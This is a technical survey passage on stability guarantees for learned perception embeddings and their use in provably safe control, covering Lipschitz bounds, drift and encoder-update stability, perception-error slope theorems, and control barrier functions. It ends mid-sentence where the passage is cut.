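# Stability guarantees for the learned embeddings of perception systems

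## What it means for an embedding to be stable

A perception system turns raw sensor data, most often camera images, into quantities that a machine can act on. In most current systems, a neural network does this in two stages. The first stage is the encoder, a learned function f that maps an input x to a vector of numbers z = f(x), called the embedding. The second is the head, a usually much smaller function h that computes the desired output from the embedding, such as a class label, a distance, or a position. One encoder can serve many heads, so a fault in the encoder reaches all of them. If the embedding moves when it should not, every output computed from it can move too. A stability guarantee is a bound on how far the embedding moves. The bound may come from a mathematical proof, a computation on a trained network, or statistics.

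A car can keep its lane using a camera behind the windscreen. Each frame x goes into the encoder. The head uses the embedding to compute the car's offset in metres from the centre of the lane, and a controller turns that offset into a steering angle. Steering changes the car's position, which changes the next frame. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) motivate *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* with nearly the same example, a car with a dashboard camera whose images depend on position and velocity through a complicated, unknown function.

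Most changes in this car's embedding are appropriate. If the car moves thirty centimetres to the left, the embedding has to change, or the head could not output the new offset. A change is a problem when nothing in the car's situation has changed to match it, and this can happen in three ways. A perturbation alters a single frame, and can come from low sun, rain on the lens, a knocked camera mount or a sticker on the road. Input drift changes the whole population of frames over months, because winter comes, the road authority repaints its lines or the lens ages, while the encoder stays the same. An encoder update, in which the manufacturer may retrain or replace the encoder, gives the same frame a different vector even though nothing outside the car has changed.

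### Definitions for perturbation, drift and update

For a perturbation, write P(x) for the set of altered versions of x that the guarantee should cover. The encoder is stable at x with bound η if

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ η for every x′ in P(x).

The left side is the embedding displacement. The condition is hard to establish because of the word "every". A thousand rainy test frames that all stay under η are encouraging, but they don't guarantee that the next frame will, and an attacker would look for a frame that the test missed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, distinguishes two properties. A model is robust if small perturbations leave its output unchanged or nearly so, and certifiable if a computation on the deployed model can establish this. Heavy data augmentation may well produce a network that is hard to fool but can't be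 proved robust.

The best-known special case is the Lipschitz condition. A function satisfies it with constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

and the smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant. If P(x) contains all images within distance ε of x, the encoder is then stable with η = Lε, for every image and every ε at once.

Sometimes nobody can prove the bound for every member of the set, and a weaker one has to do:

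Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ η ) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability may refer to the perturbation, which is then drawn at random from some model of rain or noise. Or the perturbation may be arbitrary, and the probability refers to the method of proof. Randomized smoothing is the standard example of the second kind. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote, and Brau and colleagues note that higher confidence in its certificates requires more computation. If α is 0.001 over frames, a car processing thirty frames a second has a violation every 33 seconds on average. If α is 0.001 over the proof, there is a one-in-a-thousand risk that the certificate for a given frame is void.

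Input drift calls for another kind of definition, because a frame from July has no partner among the frames from January. What one can compare is the two populations. Let D be a distance between probability distributions, for instance the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into the other. The embedding is stable under the drift with bound ρ if

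D( distribution of f(x) before, distribution of f(x) after ) ≤ ρ.

A bound on the average shift still allows individual embeddings to move far. If the embedding of one frame in a thousand moves by 50 units and the rest do not move, the average shift is only 0.05. A large average shift is not always a fault, because a car that leaves the city for the motorway should produce different embeddings.

An encoder update raises a difficulty of its own. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, trace it to the training. The usual loss functions depend only on distances or dot products between embeddings, and a rotation or reflection of the whole space leaves these unchanged. Two training runs can therefore arrive at the same geometry in two orientations, and a comparison of raw coordinates would show an enormous change where there is none of substance. So the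 definition allows the best rotation first. For test images x₁ to x_N, the update is stable with bound κ if some orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, perhaps with a reflection) gives

(1/N) · Σ ‖Q f_old(xᵢ) − f_new(xᵢ)‖² ≤ κ².

Maystre and colleagues prove that such a Q exists, with an explicit κ, whenever the dot products among the old embeddings roughly match those among the new ones. The old head keeps working on the new embeddings only if someone first undoes the rotation. When the two encoders produce vectors with different numbers of entries, *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) replaces the rotation with a rectangular counterpart. If the new vectors have more entries, part of each falls outside the old space and never reaches the old head.

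For small updates, such as light fine-tuning, we can use a stricter definition without rotation or averaging. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) calls a family of networks stable around a given setting of the weights if any change of at most τ per layer moves the output by less than ε on every input.

### Global and local Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz condition above is global, meaning that it applies to every pair of inputs in the domain. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state it in this form and also allow different norms on the input and output. For a camera, the domain includes static and many other images that it will never record on a road. A global constant therefore tends to be large, and the computable bounds on it are larger still. The easiest bound to compute is the product of the layers' constants,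 which Brau and colleagues describe as typically far too pessimistic. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a product above a million, even if the network never stretches the difference between two real frames more than tenfold. Brau and colleagues also state that standard layers have a finite constant, with the exception of attention layers, the building blocks of transformer networks.

A local Lipschitz constant covers only pairs of inputs inside a chosen region, such as a ball of radius r around one frame. For a differentiable network, it equals the largest factor by which the derivative stretches any vector at any point in that ball. It can be much smaller than the global constant, which makes it much more useful as long as the inputs stay in the region.

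Dean and colleagues use a still weaker condition, which compares each point of the ball only with its centre. A function e has slope at most S around x₀ if ‖e(x) − e(x₀)‖ ≤ S · ‖x − x₀‖ for every x in the ball. Such a function may still jump between two points away from the centre, which a local Lipschitz constant rules out. They apply the condition to the perception error as a function of the car's state, not to the embedding itself, and use a state from the training data as the centre.

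### The choice of distance and of perturbation set

A value of η is meaningful only for a specified distance. Euclidean distance suits a head that is linear or nearly so. Cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is common in search engines and other systems that rank items by similarity. For embeddings of unit length the choice hardly matters, since the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. Without that normalization, cosine distance can miss a failure. For example, if fog halves an embedding's length without changing its direction, the cosine distance between the original and the changed embedding is zero, but a linear head with no constant term outputs half the true offset.

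The allowed input changes must be defined with the same care. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Limiting the change in each number to one grey level (1/255) still permits a Euclidean change of about 1.5, because the small changes add up, so a certificate for Euclidean radius 0.5 does not cover every change within that limit. Ordinary changes during driving are not small in any pixel norm. If the camera turns by a degree, the lane markings shift by a few pixels, and every pixel along their edges flips between dark and bright. *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (2016), an older mathematical treatment, handles the two cases separately. Its feature extractor has Lipschitz constant 1 for distances between signals, and a further bound limits the effect of deformations for a class of cartoon-like images. The guarantee covers only the changes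 in P(x), so a sensible P(x) for the car lists several families of changes: pixel noise up to some size, camera rotation up to a degree, and rain up to some intensity.

### From the embedding to the output

If the head has Lipschitz constant K, one line carries a bound on the embedding through to the output:

‖h(f(x′)) − h(f(x))‖ ≤ K · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ Kη.

Luo and colleagues give the general rule that the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. The encoder's bound and the head's constant can be multiplied only if both use the same distance on the embedding. Suppose the car's head has K = 2 metres per unit of embedding distance, and a certificate bounds the embedding shift from rain by η = 0.1. Then rain can shift the reported offset by at most 20 centimetres.

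A head that returns a class label has no finite Lipschitz constant K, because the label jumps at the boundary between classes. Brau and colleagues therefore apply the Lipschitz condition to the continuous scores behind the label, and compare how much the scores can change with the highest-scoring class's margin over the runner-up.

The inequality also limits only the change in the output, not the error. If the head is already 40 centimetres wrong on the dry frame, it can be 60 centimetres wrong on the wet one. In general, the perception error is at most the error on the clean frame plus Kη. Brau and colleagues note that where a classifier is confidently wrong, a certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

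### The constant encoder, and why stability needs separation

An encoder that maps every image to the same vector satisfies all of these definitions perfectly. Its displacement is zero with probability 1 for any perturbation set, and its Lipschitz constant is also zero. Its embeddings have the same distribution, a single point, before and after any drift. If an update changes the constant vector to another of the same length, a rotation maps the new vector back to the old one. But the car cannot steer with this encoder, because the head returns the same offset whether the car is centred or halfway off the road. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) raises the same objection to stability bounds on text encoders.

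Some training methods reward collapse to a constant encoder. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that a constant encoder minimizes two losses used for training on unlabelled images, bringing both to zero. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) makes the same observation about losses that reward predicting embeddings. It proposes a loss under which no constant encoder is even a local minimum, provided that some encoder places the state a system actually reaches closer than an average candidate.

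A useful definition must therefore also require that states needing different actions have embeddings that are far enough apart. Suppose two positions of the car require different steering and their clean embeddings are at least m apart. If a perturbation moves either embedding by at most η, and η is less than m/2, then each perturbed embedding is still closer to its own clean embedding than to the other position's, so a head can distinguish the two positions.

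Quoting η without m also makes it possible to lower η just by rescaling the embeddings. Dividing every embedding by 100 makes η a hundred times smaller. But m shrinks too, and a head now needs a K a hundred times larger to output the same offsets, so Kη is unchanged. K has to grow because if a head with constant K correctly outputs two positions that are δ metres apart, their embeddings must be at least δ/K apart.

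The textbook way to write both halves at once is the bi-Lipschitz condition,

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖, with 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the upper bound keeps the embedding from reacting to meaningless changes in the pixels, while the lower bound prevents feature collapse, in which distinct inputs end up with the same embedding. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) likewise uses the lower bound to keep networks from responding too little to their input. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) lists the two-sided bound among its desired properties and adds a practical test that withholds part of the training data and checks that the withheld data's embeddings do not collapse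 onto those already in use.

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no map from n dimensions to fewer than n can be bi-Lipschitz, so an encoder that compresses 150,528 numbers into 512 cannot satisfy the lower bound taken literally. They argue informally that an image can change in more directions than its embedding can, so at every image there are some directions in which the embedding does not change, to first order. Many tiny steps, each along such a direction, lead to a distant image with nearly the same embedding. An encoder probably should have such pairs of images, since a lower bound in pixel distance would prevent the lane-keeping encoder from ignoring the colour of the sky.

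More recent definitions require less. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) requires an embedding to separate two points only if they are at least δ apart, measured along the surface on which the data lie. For classification, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if images of different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that for such data a classifier exists that labels every image correctly, even after any perturbation up to size r. Real image collections seem to meet this condition. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, any two training images of different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, while the usual test attack changes each value by at most 0.031. Stability and accuracy are therefore compatible in principle, although Yang and colleagues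 found that existing training methods fell well short of achieving both.

Lane keeping has no such gaps between classes, because the offset varies continuously and neighbouring positions look almost alike. So one can require clearly different embeddings only for positions further apart than the controller's tolerance.

Whether trained encoders separate the inputs they should has to be measured, and in one test on text they mostly did not. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* took 209 short questions and produced 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits of each. An encoder passed on a question if every meaning-changing edit moved the embedding further than every paraphrase did. A strong commercial encoder, text-embedding-3-large, passed on about 30% of the questions, and an open one passed on about 20%. The likely reason is that encoders place short texts largely by their surface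 wording, and a negation changes only a word or two while a paraphrase may rewrite the sentence. The test is strict, since a single odd paraphrase can make an encoder fail a question, and results on text may not carry over to road scenes. But the same problem could easily occur with a camera, because low sun changes most of the pixels in a frame while a small sideways movement of the car changes relatively few.

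### Knowledge continuity, an average-case alternative

A worst-case bound gives the strangest input as much weight as the commonest. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, average instead. They compare a data point x with a random second point x′, divide the difference in the network's loss by the distance between the two embeddings, and take the mean over x′:

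volatility(x) = E[ |loss(x) − loss(x′)| / ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ].

Volatility is high where the network does well on one point and badly on others that it embeds nearby. A network is knowledge continuous with constant ε if its volatility, averaged over the data, stays below ε. Sun and colleagues show that, for such a network, among points whose embeddings lie within δ of a small reference set, the probability of a loss difference above t is at most about εδ/t. The definition needs no distance between inputs, which makes it attractive for text. Volatility alone explained 35% of the variation in how often a standard attack succeeded against a range of language models.

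The averaging is a serious drawback for a vehicle. Sun and colleagues say that the definition leaves out atypical points even when they are volatile, and atypical frames are the ones a safety engineer worries about. Knowledge continuity also has a trivial solution, the reverse of the constant encoder. If all embeddings are spread far enough apart, the volatility goes to zero whatever the network does. Sun and colleagues acknowledge such degenerate cases and set them aside as unreasonable.

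### Why a controller needs the bound

A control engineer can design around a sensor's errors if their size has a known limit. Dean and colleagues treat the camera, encoder and head together as one sensor whose output is the true quantity plus an error e. They design for the worst error within a bound, because perception errors do not follow the Gaussian distribution that much of classical control assumes. The bound is needed because a controller that steers quickly to correct a real offset of two metres will steer just as quickly in response to a false one. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) uses a uniform bound on the error that holds while the measured part of the state stays within some radius. This creates a circular dependency, because the bound holds only near the training data, the car stays near the training data only if the controller works, and the controller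 works only if the bound holds. Dean and colleagues resolve it with a condition on how fast the error grows and how strongly the control loop amplifies it.

In control theory, stability means that after a disturbance the car returns towards the centre of the lane and stays near it. A stable embedding does not ensure this. Suppose the controller removes a fraction g of the reported offset at each step. With g = 0.5, the offset halves at every step if perception is perfect, and the car settles to within 10 centimetres of the centre if the perception error is at most 10 centimetres. With g = 2.5, the car overshoots at every step and ends up 1.5 times as far from the centre on the other side, even with perfect perception, so no encoder can fix the problem. A stable control loop also does not require the embedding to stay fixed, because the embedding can change by any amount in directions that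 do not affect the head's output.

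## Theorems on how much perception error a controller can tolerate

A bound on the error of a learned perception system holds only near its training data, and a badly steered car may leave that region. Dean and colleagues proved in 2019 that a guarantee is still possible, and they believed it was the first of its kind for vision-based control.

### Perception as a noisy sensor

The state of the machine is p, which for a car means its position and velocity. The engineer knows the linear function that gives the next state from the current state, the steering command and some outside disturbance. Nobody knows the function q that turns a state into a camera image, x = q(p). This function depends on the lens, the road, the light and everything else in view.

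The encoder f and the head h then compute h(f(q(p))). The result should equal Cp, where the matrix C picks out the part of the state that the controller needs, such as the offset from the lane centre. The perception error is the difference:

e(p) = h(f(q(p))) − Cp.

The controller receives Cp + e(p). Unlike random sensor noise, the error e(p) is a fixed function of the state, so a car that returns to the same spot gets the same error again. Averaging over many frames therefore doesn't reduce it, as it would random noise.

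### The error slope

For this error and a training state p_d, the slope condition from the previous section reads

‖e(p) − e(p_d)‖ ≤ S · ‖p − p_d‖ for every p within distance r of p_d.

If S is 0.2, moving one metre away from a training position can add at most 20 centimetres of error. S is therefore a rate per unit of state, unlike a network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how far the output moves per unit of pixel change.

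S also depends on the encoder, the head and the scene together, because q appears in e. The same network may have a small S on a road with crisp markings and a large one on the same road under snow. S has to be measured again when winter changes q or an encoder update changes f.

A certified Lipschitz constant of the encoder, which some network designs provide, gives a valid bound on S, but one too loose to be useful. Suppose the encoder has constant L, the head has constant K, and the image changes by at most L_q per metre of movement. Then the slope of e is at most K·L·L_q + 1 when C simply picks out the offset. If perception is accurate, its output has to rise by a metre when the car moves a metre, so K·L·L_q is at least 1 and the bound is at least 2, even though perfect perception has S = 0. The bound is loose because e is the difference between the perceived and true offsets, whose changes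 should cancel, and the Lipschitz constant limits only how fast the perceived offset changes.

### Two lemmas

Let R₀ be the largest perception error at the training states themselves. If the car is within distance D of a training state, and D is at most r, then the triangle inequality gives

error ≤ S·D + R₀.

Dean and colleagues give this lemma the title "closeness implies generalization". The second lemma runs the other way. In a linear loop the state is a sum of two responses, one to outside disturbances and one to perception errors. Let N be the nominal distance, meaning how far the car would stray from the training states if perception were perfect, and let G be the closed-loop gain. If the error never exceeds E, then

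distance from the training data ≤ N + G·E.

G depends on the controller, and for the lane-keeping car we can work it out by hand. Suppose again that the controller removes a fraction g of the reported offset at each step. A perception error then moves the car by g times its size, and the part of that movement left over shrinks by the factor |1 − g| at each later step. In the worst case all these leftovers point the same way, and the series adds up to

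G = g / (1 − |1 − g|).

For any g up to 1, G equals 1, so the car ends up off centre by no more than the perception error. At g = 4/3, the car overshoots a little at every step and G is 2. As g approaches 2, G grows without limit.

The nominal distance N follows from the same series without the leading g. If side wind pushes the car by at most 20 centimetres per step and the training images all come from the lane centre, N is 0.2/(1 − |1 − g|) metres, or 30 centimetres at g = 4/3. For a machine that follows a list of waypoints, Dean and colleagues bound N by the largest step between waypoints times the loop's response to such a step, plus the distance between the planned route and the training data.

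### The condition that joins them

Putting the first lemma into the second gives D ≤ N + G(S·D + R₀). If S·G is below 1, one can solve for D:

D ≤ (N + G·R₀) / (1 − S·G).

The slope S is only known out to radius r, so this distance must not exceed r. Rearranged as a limit on the controller, that requirement becomes the condition of the theorem:

G ≤ (1 − N/r) / (S + R₀/r).

Each lemma can assume what the other proves without making the argument circular, because the state at a given step depends only on errors from earlier steps. If the car has stayed within the bound up to now, the errors so far have been small enough to keep the next state within the bound too. The same argument applies to the step after it.

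If S = 0.2, R₀ = 0.05, N = 0.3 and r = 1, with distances in metres, the limit on G is 0.7/0.25 = 2.8. A gain of G = 2 is below this limit, so the car always stays within 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 metres of the training data. If the slope S doubles to 0.4, the limit falls to 0.7/0.45 = 1.56 and the guarantee is lost. The formula for D would then give 2 metres, which is outside the one-metre radius where the slope is known. If the slope of 0.4 held out to 2 metres, the gain would only just meet the condition again, but a deviation of 2 metres could put the car in the next lane.

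A different controller can tolerate the worse perception system's errors. The table keeps the same side wind, R₀ and r, and varies only the fraction g.

| Fraction g removed per step | G | N (m) | Distance bound at S = 0.2 | Distance bound at S = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.56 m | 0.75 m |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 m | 0.42 m |
| 4/3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.67 m | no guarantee |

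The controller in the first row fails even with the better perception. Its weak corrections hardly amplify errors, but they let the wind push the car outside the region covered by the training data. Real vehicles have inertia, so no setting works as well for them as g = 1 does in this example, and Dean and colleagues note that the machine's dynamics limit how small G can be. Their design method therefore includes the condition as a constraint when searching for a controller. For a fixed error bound, the search is a convex optimization problem, and the bound itself is chosen by trying different values.

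Substituting D back into the first lemma gives the bound on the perception error itself:

error ≤ (S·N + R₀) / (1 − S·G).

In the example, the bound is 0.11/0.6, or about 18 centimetres. The December 2019 preprint prints the numerator as N + R₀, without the factor S, which would give 58 centimetres. This looks like a mistake, since the proof leads to the version with S. It is harmless for slopes below 1, where the printed bound is larger than necessary, but for slopes above 1 the printed bound is smaller than the two lemmas support, so a designer should use the derived one.

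### Where a bound on the embedding comes in

The results so far assume that the image is an exact function of the state, with no disturbances such as rain or a sticker on the road. Dean and colleagues remark that many of their results extend easily to noise if the perception system's response to it is bounded. A certificate on the embedding supplies such a bound. If the certificate limits the embedding's displacement to η, the error at every state grows by at most Kη, so R₀ + Kη replaces R₀ throughout.

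With the numbers of the example (S = 0.2, G = 2, N = 0.3), the distance bound stays within one metre as long as Kη is at most 10 centimetres. For a head with K = 2 metres per unit of embedding distance, η may be at most 0.05. The rain certificate from the previous section, with η = 0.1, is too weak for this loop. It is strong enough if the controller uses g = 1, which gives a distance bound of 56 centimetres. Whether an embedding bound is strong enough therefore depends on the controller, the error slope and the training data. The embedding bound also covers only one term, so the worked example at S = 0.4 fails even with η = 0.

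### Whether the condition is too strict

The lane-keeping car suggests that this argument has little slack, even though arguments that multiply worst-case gains are among the most cautious in robust control. If perception exaggerates every offset by a fraction S, so that e(p) = S·p, and g = 4/3, then each step multiplies the offset by 1 − (4/3)(1 + S). At S = 0.5 this factor is −1, and the car swings from side to side forever. Since G = 2, this happens exactly at S·G = 1.

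Dean and colleagues prove a general version for machines that should settle at a fixed point where perception is exact, which removes N and R₀ and leaves the condition G < 1/S. For a class of control loops, they construct an error function with slope S under which the machine settles if and only if the controller's gain limit is below 1/S. Their example is a double integrator, an object whose commands change its velocity, which in turn changes its position, with the textbook optimal controller for Gaussian noise. The constructed error lowers both the reported position and the reported velocity by the position divided by G, and this stops the object from settling.

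The result proves only that *some* error function with slope S makes the controller fail. A real perception system may have one that the controller tolerates. But an engineer who knows only S cannot tell which kind the system has, so no better condition on S alone is available for these loops.

For the lane-keeping car, the condition also rules out the constant encoder, which passes every definition of embedding stability. If the head outputs zero at every position, then e(p) = −p and the error slope S is exactly 1. The guarantee would then require G below 1, but G is never below 1 for this car. The condition doesn't need an added separation requirement, because S measures the output's error relative to the true position.

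### Measuring the slope

Someone still has to find S. Dean and colleagues propose to collect further data on a dense grid around each training state, compute the slope from the centre to each grid point, and take the largest one, Ŝ. The true slope may be larger between grid points. If the grid has spacing ε, the error function has a local Lipschitz constant Λ, and the steepest slope occurs at least a distance τ from the centre, then

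S ≤ Ŝ·(1 + ε/τ) + Λ·ε/τ.

For example, with Ŝ = 0.15, Λ = 0.35, ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, the right side is 0.2. But Λ and τ are assumptions about a function that nobody can write down, so the proof depends on a guess at smoothness as well as a measured quantity. The grid also requires many points. Covering radius 1 at spacing 0.05 takes about 20 points per dimension, or 400 around each training state in two dimensions and 160,000 in four.

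*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, by Dean and Recht, gives an example of a perception error that tests can miss. A one-dimensional machine is unstable unless the controller corrects it. Perception is perfect at every position in an interval except one, where its output is zero, and the output is also zero outside the interval. For a linear tracking controller, they construct a reference path that stays inside the interval but passes through the bad point, which makes the machine's position diverge to infinity. A test on random positions in the interval would almost surely measure an average error of exactly zero. A grid would miss the point too, and only the assumption of a finite Λ excludes it. A low mean error on held-out images, the usual measure of quality in machine learning, therefore does not guarantee stability.

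Dean and Recht instead prove a bound that holds at every position in a region. During training, a simple but noisy second sensor supplies the labels, and a stabilizing controller drives the machine to positions spread evenly over the region. The perception map then averages the labels of the training images close to the current one. Treating neighbouring positions as the same causes an error that shrinks as the neighbourhood gets smaller, and label noise causes an error that shrinks as the neighbourhood takes in more images. With enough data, both errors are small across the region with high probability, and a controller that treats the estimate as exact gets close to the best achievable tracking performance.

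The amount of data needed again grows with the dimension. The excess cost scales as T^(−1/(n + 4)), where T is the number of samples and n is the number of state quantities that affect the image. Halving it takes 64 times as much data for n = 2 and 1,024 times as much for n = 6, as for a drone whose camera can shift and turn in every direction. The proof also requires that every position produces a different image, which Dean and Recht consider reasonable in surroundings with enough visual features. In a long tunnel with identical lamps, this condition would fail for the position along the road, though probably not for the offset.

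### Trials on synthetic images and in a driving simulator

Dean and colleagues tested their controller on two visual tasks. The first uses 64 × 64 pixel images of a blurry white circle moving over a black background. The second uses 800 × 600 pixel dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In both, the controlled object is a double integrator in the plane that has to follow a repeating path.

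They used three perception maps. For the circle, a linear function of the pixels was enough. For CARLA, they trained a network with one convolutional layer on about 30,000 images and fitted a linear map from its features to position and heading. In the sense used here, the network is an encoder and the linear map is a head, though the encoder is tiny by current standards. The third map, also for CARLA, was a simplified version of ORB-SLAM, a localization program that matches visual features in the current image against stored images with known positions. The stored images came from one drive of 200 points. For all three maps, the measured error grew with distance from the nearest training point, as the slope condition assumes.

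Each map then ran in closed loop for 200 rollouts per map, with controllers designed with and without the condition on G. The controllers designed without it were the textbook controller for Gaussian noise and one that minimizes the worst deviation under bounded noise. Both drove the object away from the training data until perception failed and the closed loop failed with it. The controllers designed with the condition kept the object within a bounded distance of the data, even with ORB-SLAM, which can violate the smoothness assumption when its feature matching fails. Dean and colleagues suggest that feature matching did not fail under their controller.

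The comparison supports the mechanism, because the same perception map works under one controller and fails under another. It is a weaker test of the guarantee, because the theorem is about the worst rollout, while the plots show the median and quartiles of the tracking error over the 200 rollouts. The motion is also far simpler than a car's. In *Seeing is Believing*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues pursue guarantees for nonlinear dynamics from high-resolution images, with error bounds that vary with the state.

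### Adding a safety margin for perception error

Staying near the training data is an indirect form of safety. Often an engineer can name the safe states directly, for instance all states in which the car is between the lane edges. A control barrier function b does this by being positive or zero at safe states and negative elsewhere. The controller may choose any command u for which b does not fall too fast:

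rate of change of b ≥ −α(b),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The machine may approach the edge of the safe set, but only at a speed that shrinks to nothing as it gets there. A program between the ordinary controller and the motors enforces this by replacing each command with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality.

The inequality needs the true state, and with a camera only an estimate is at hand. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore build in a margin. For the machines they consider, the rate of change of b has the form F(p) + M(p)·u, where F is the natural motion and M is the effect of the command. If the estimate p̂ is off by at most ε, each term in the inequality is off by at most ε times its own Lipschitz constant. Demanding

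F(p̂) + M(p̂)·u − ε·(L_F + L_α + L_M·‖u‖) ≥ −α(b(p̂))

then ensures that the original inequality holds at the true state, wherever within ε of the estimate that is. Here L_F, L_M and L_α are the Lipschitz constants of F, of M and of α(b) as functions of the state. The last term in the bracket penalizes large commands, since a strong push is risky when its effect is uncertain.

A car approaching a wall is a simple example. Let b be the distance to the wall, let the command be the velocity, and take α(b) = 2b. With perfect perception, a car half a metre from the wall may approach at up to 1 metre per second. If the distance estimate may be wrong by up to 20 centimetres, the inequality becomes the one for a car 20 centimetres closer, and the limit falls to 0.6 metres per second.

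This guarantee avoids the circle of the earlier theorem in another way. It takes an error bound that covers the entire safe set, and then shows that the machine never leaves the set. The burden falls on ε. If it is too large, no command satisfies the inequality and the method has nothing to offer. Dean, Taylor and colleagues derive the largest tolerable error at each state:

ε(p) < max{ ‖M(p)‖ / (2·L_M), (F(p) + α(b(p))) / (2·(L_F + L_α)) }.

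Either commands must have a strong effect that varies little from state to state, or the natural motion must already be safe by a comfortable margin. The formula specifies how much error the perception system can make in each state, and some states tolerate far more than others. Training images should therefore be densest where the tolerance is smallest. Dean, Taylor and colleagues compute the required density for a simple model of how nearby data reduces the error.

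They tested the method in simulation on a Segway, a two-wheeled platform that falls over unless a controller balances it. The safe set limited the pitch angle and pitch rate. In the first trial, they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch angle. From the same starting point, the Segway left the safe set with the standard barrier function but stayed inside with the margin for ε = 0.2. In the second trial, a regression trained on 800 images from a virtual camera estimated position and pitch, and the outcome was the same.

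In the second trial, the largest estimation error was 0.183 in the run with the standard filter and 0.201 in the run with the margin. The run with the margin stayed safe, presumably because worst-case margins leave some slack, but the theorem did not cover it because its error slightly exceeded the assumed bound of 0.2. The Lipschitz constants in the inequality also came from a grid of sampled states, not from a proof. For practical use, Dean, Taylor and colleagues describe a version that penalizes violations of the inequality instead of forbidding them, so that the program always finds some command. They acknowledge that this version does not necessarily enforce safety. *Robust Perception-Based Control* reports simulations and experiments on a Segway platform with an onboard stereo camera.

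### Proving safety in the latent space

The theorems so far treat the embedding as a stage on the way to a position estimate. One could also design the controller directly on the embedding, or latent state, and prove its safety there. A latent state with few variables would reduce the computation needed, since searching for barrier functions, or for Lyapunov functions (energy-like quantities that shrink as a system settles), becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. But the proof would apply only to a model of the machine, which may not match how the machine behaves.

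Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out when such a proof carries over. Let E be an encoder from the full state to a shorter latent state. There are two ways to find the latent state one step ahead: let the real machine move and encode the result, or encode first and let the latent model move. The model is approximately conjugate to the machine, with error γ, if the two answers never differ by more than γ in the region of interest:

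‖E(next state of p) − model's next state from E(p)‖ ≤ γ.

Suppose a Lyapunov function V on the latent space shrinks by a factor ρ at every step of the model and has Lipschitz constant L. On the real machine each step can then add at most L·γ to it, and summing these additions gives

V(E(p_t)) ≤ ρᵗ · V(E(p₀)) + L·γ/(1 − ρ).

The machine settles into a region around the target, and the region's size is proportional to the modelling error. A second version of the condition compares the two answers in the original space instead. The result likewise extends to barrier functions, with the safe threshold shifted by L·γ/α, where α is now a constant rate.

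For a cart balancing a pole, Lutkus and colleagues compressed the four state variables to two with a learned encoder. They estimated L = 25.6, γ = 0.0183 and ρ = 0.85, which puts the final region at V ≤ 3.13. The region that the system provably does not leave was V ≤ 6.71, so the result is informative, but only modestly. Evaluating the mismatch directly instead of bounding it by L·γ shrank the final region to V ≤ 1.93. In simulation, the cart and pole converged from a much larger set of starting points and came much closer to the target than the theory guarantees. Lutkus and colleagues point out that the demonstration is not a rigorous proof for this system, because they checked the conditions on a grid.

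Their second case has exact numbers because they wrote the encoder by hand. The two vehicles have six state variables, and the encoder keeps three: their relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. Unmodelled forces can change the relative velocity by at most 1, and α is 2, so the theorem requires an extra distance of 1/2. To keep the vehicles at least 4.5 apart, the latent controller is therefore set to keep them 5 apart. In simulation, the disturbance always pushed the vehicles together, but the controlled vehicle still reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 to the other.

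Both theorems depend on what the encoder discards. Whenever the latent state has fewer entries than the full state, the machine can move in some direction without changing its embedding, so an embedding that settles does not prove that the machine has settled. For safety, Lutkus and colleagues count a latent state as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. An encoder that maps safe and unsafe states to the same latent state therefore shrinks the certified set, and a constant encoder leaves it empty. The Lyapunov theorem lacks this protection, since V never changes under a constant encoder. Lutkus and colleagues rely on training to prevent this, by also requiring a decoder to reconstruct the state.

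In both cases the encoder reads the full state rather than a camera image, and Lutkus and colleagues leave control from images to future work. If each state produced exactly one image, the composition f(q(p)) would formally be an encoder of the state, and the theorems would apply to it, with the scene included as it is in S. But a single frame doesn't show velocity, so two cars in the same position at different speeds would get the same embedding even though they need different steering.

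## Proofs from the design of the encoder

The worked example in the previous section needed an embedding bound of η = 0.05 but didn't show how to obtain one. One way is to design the architecture so that restrictions on every layer of the encoder make the bound hold for any weights training may produce.

Since the constants of successive layers multiply to an upper bound, keeping every layer's constant at or below 1 does the same for the whole encoder, whatever its depth:

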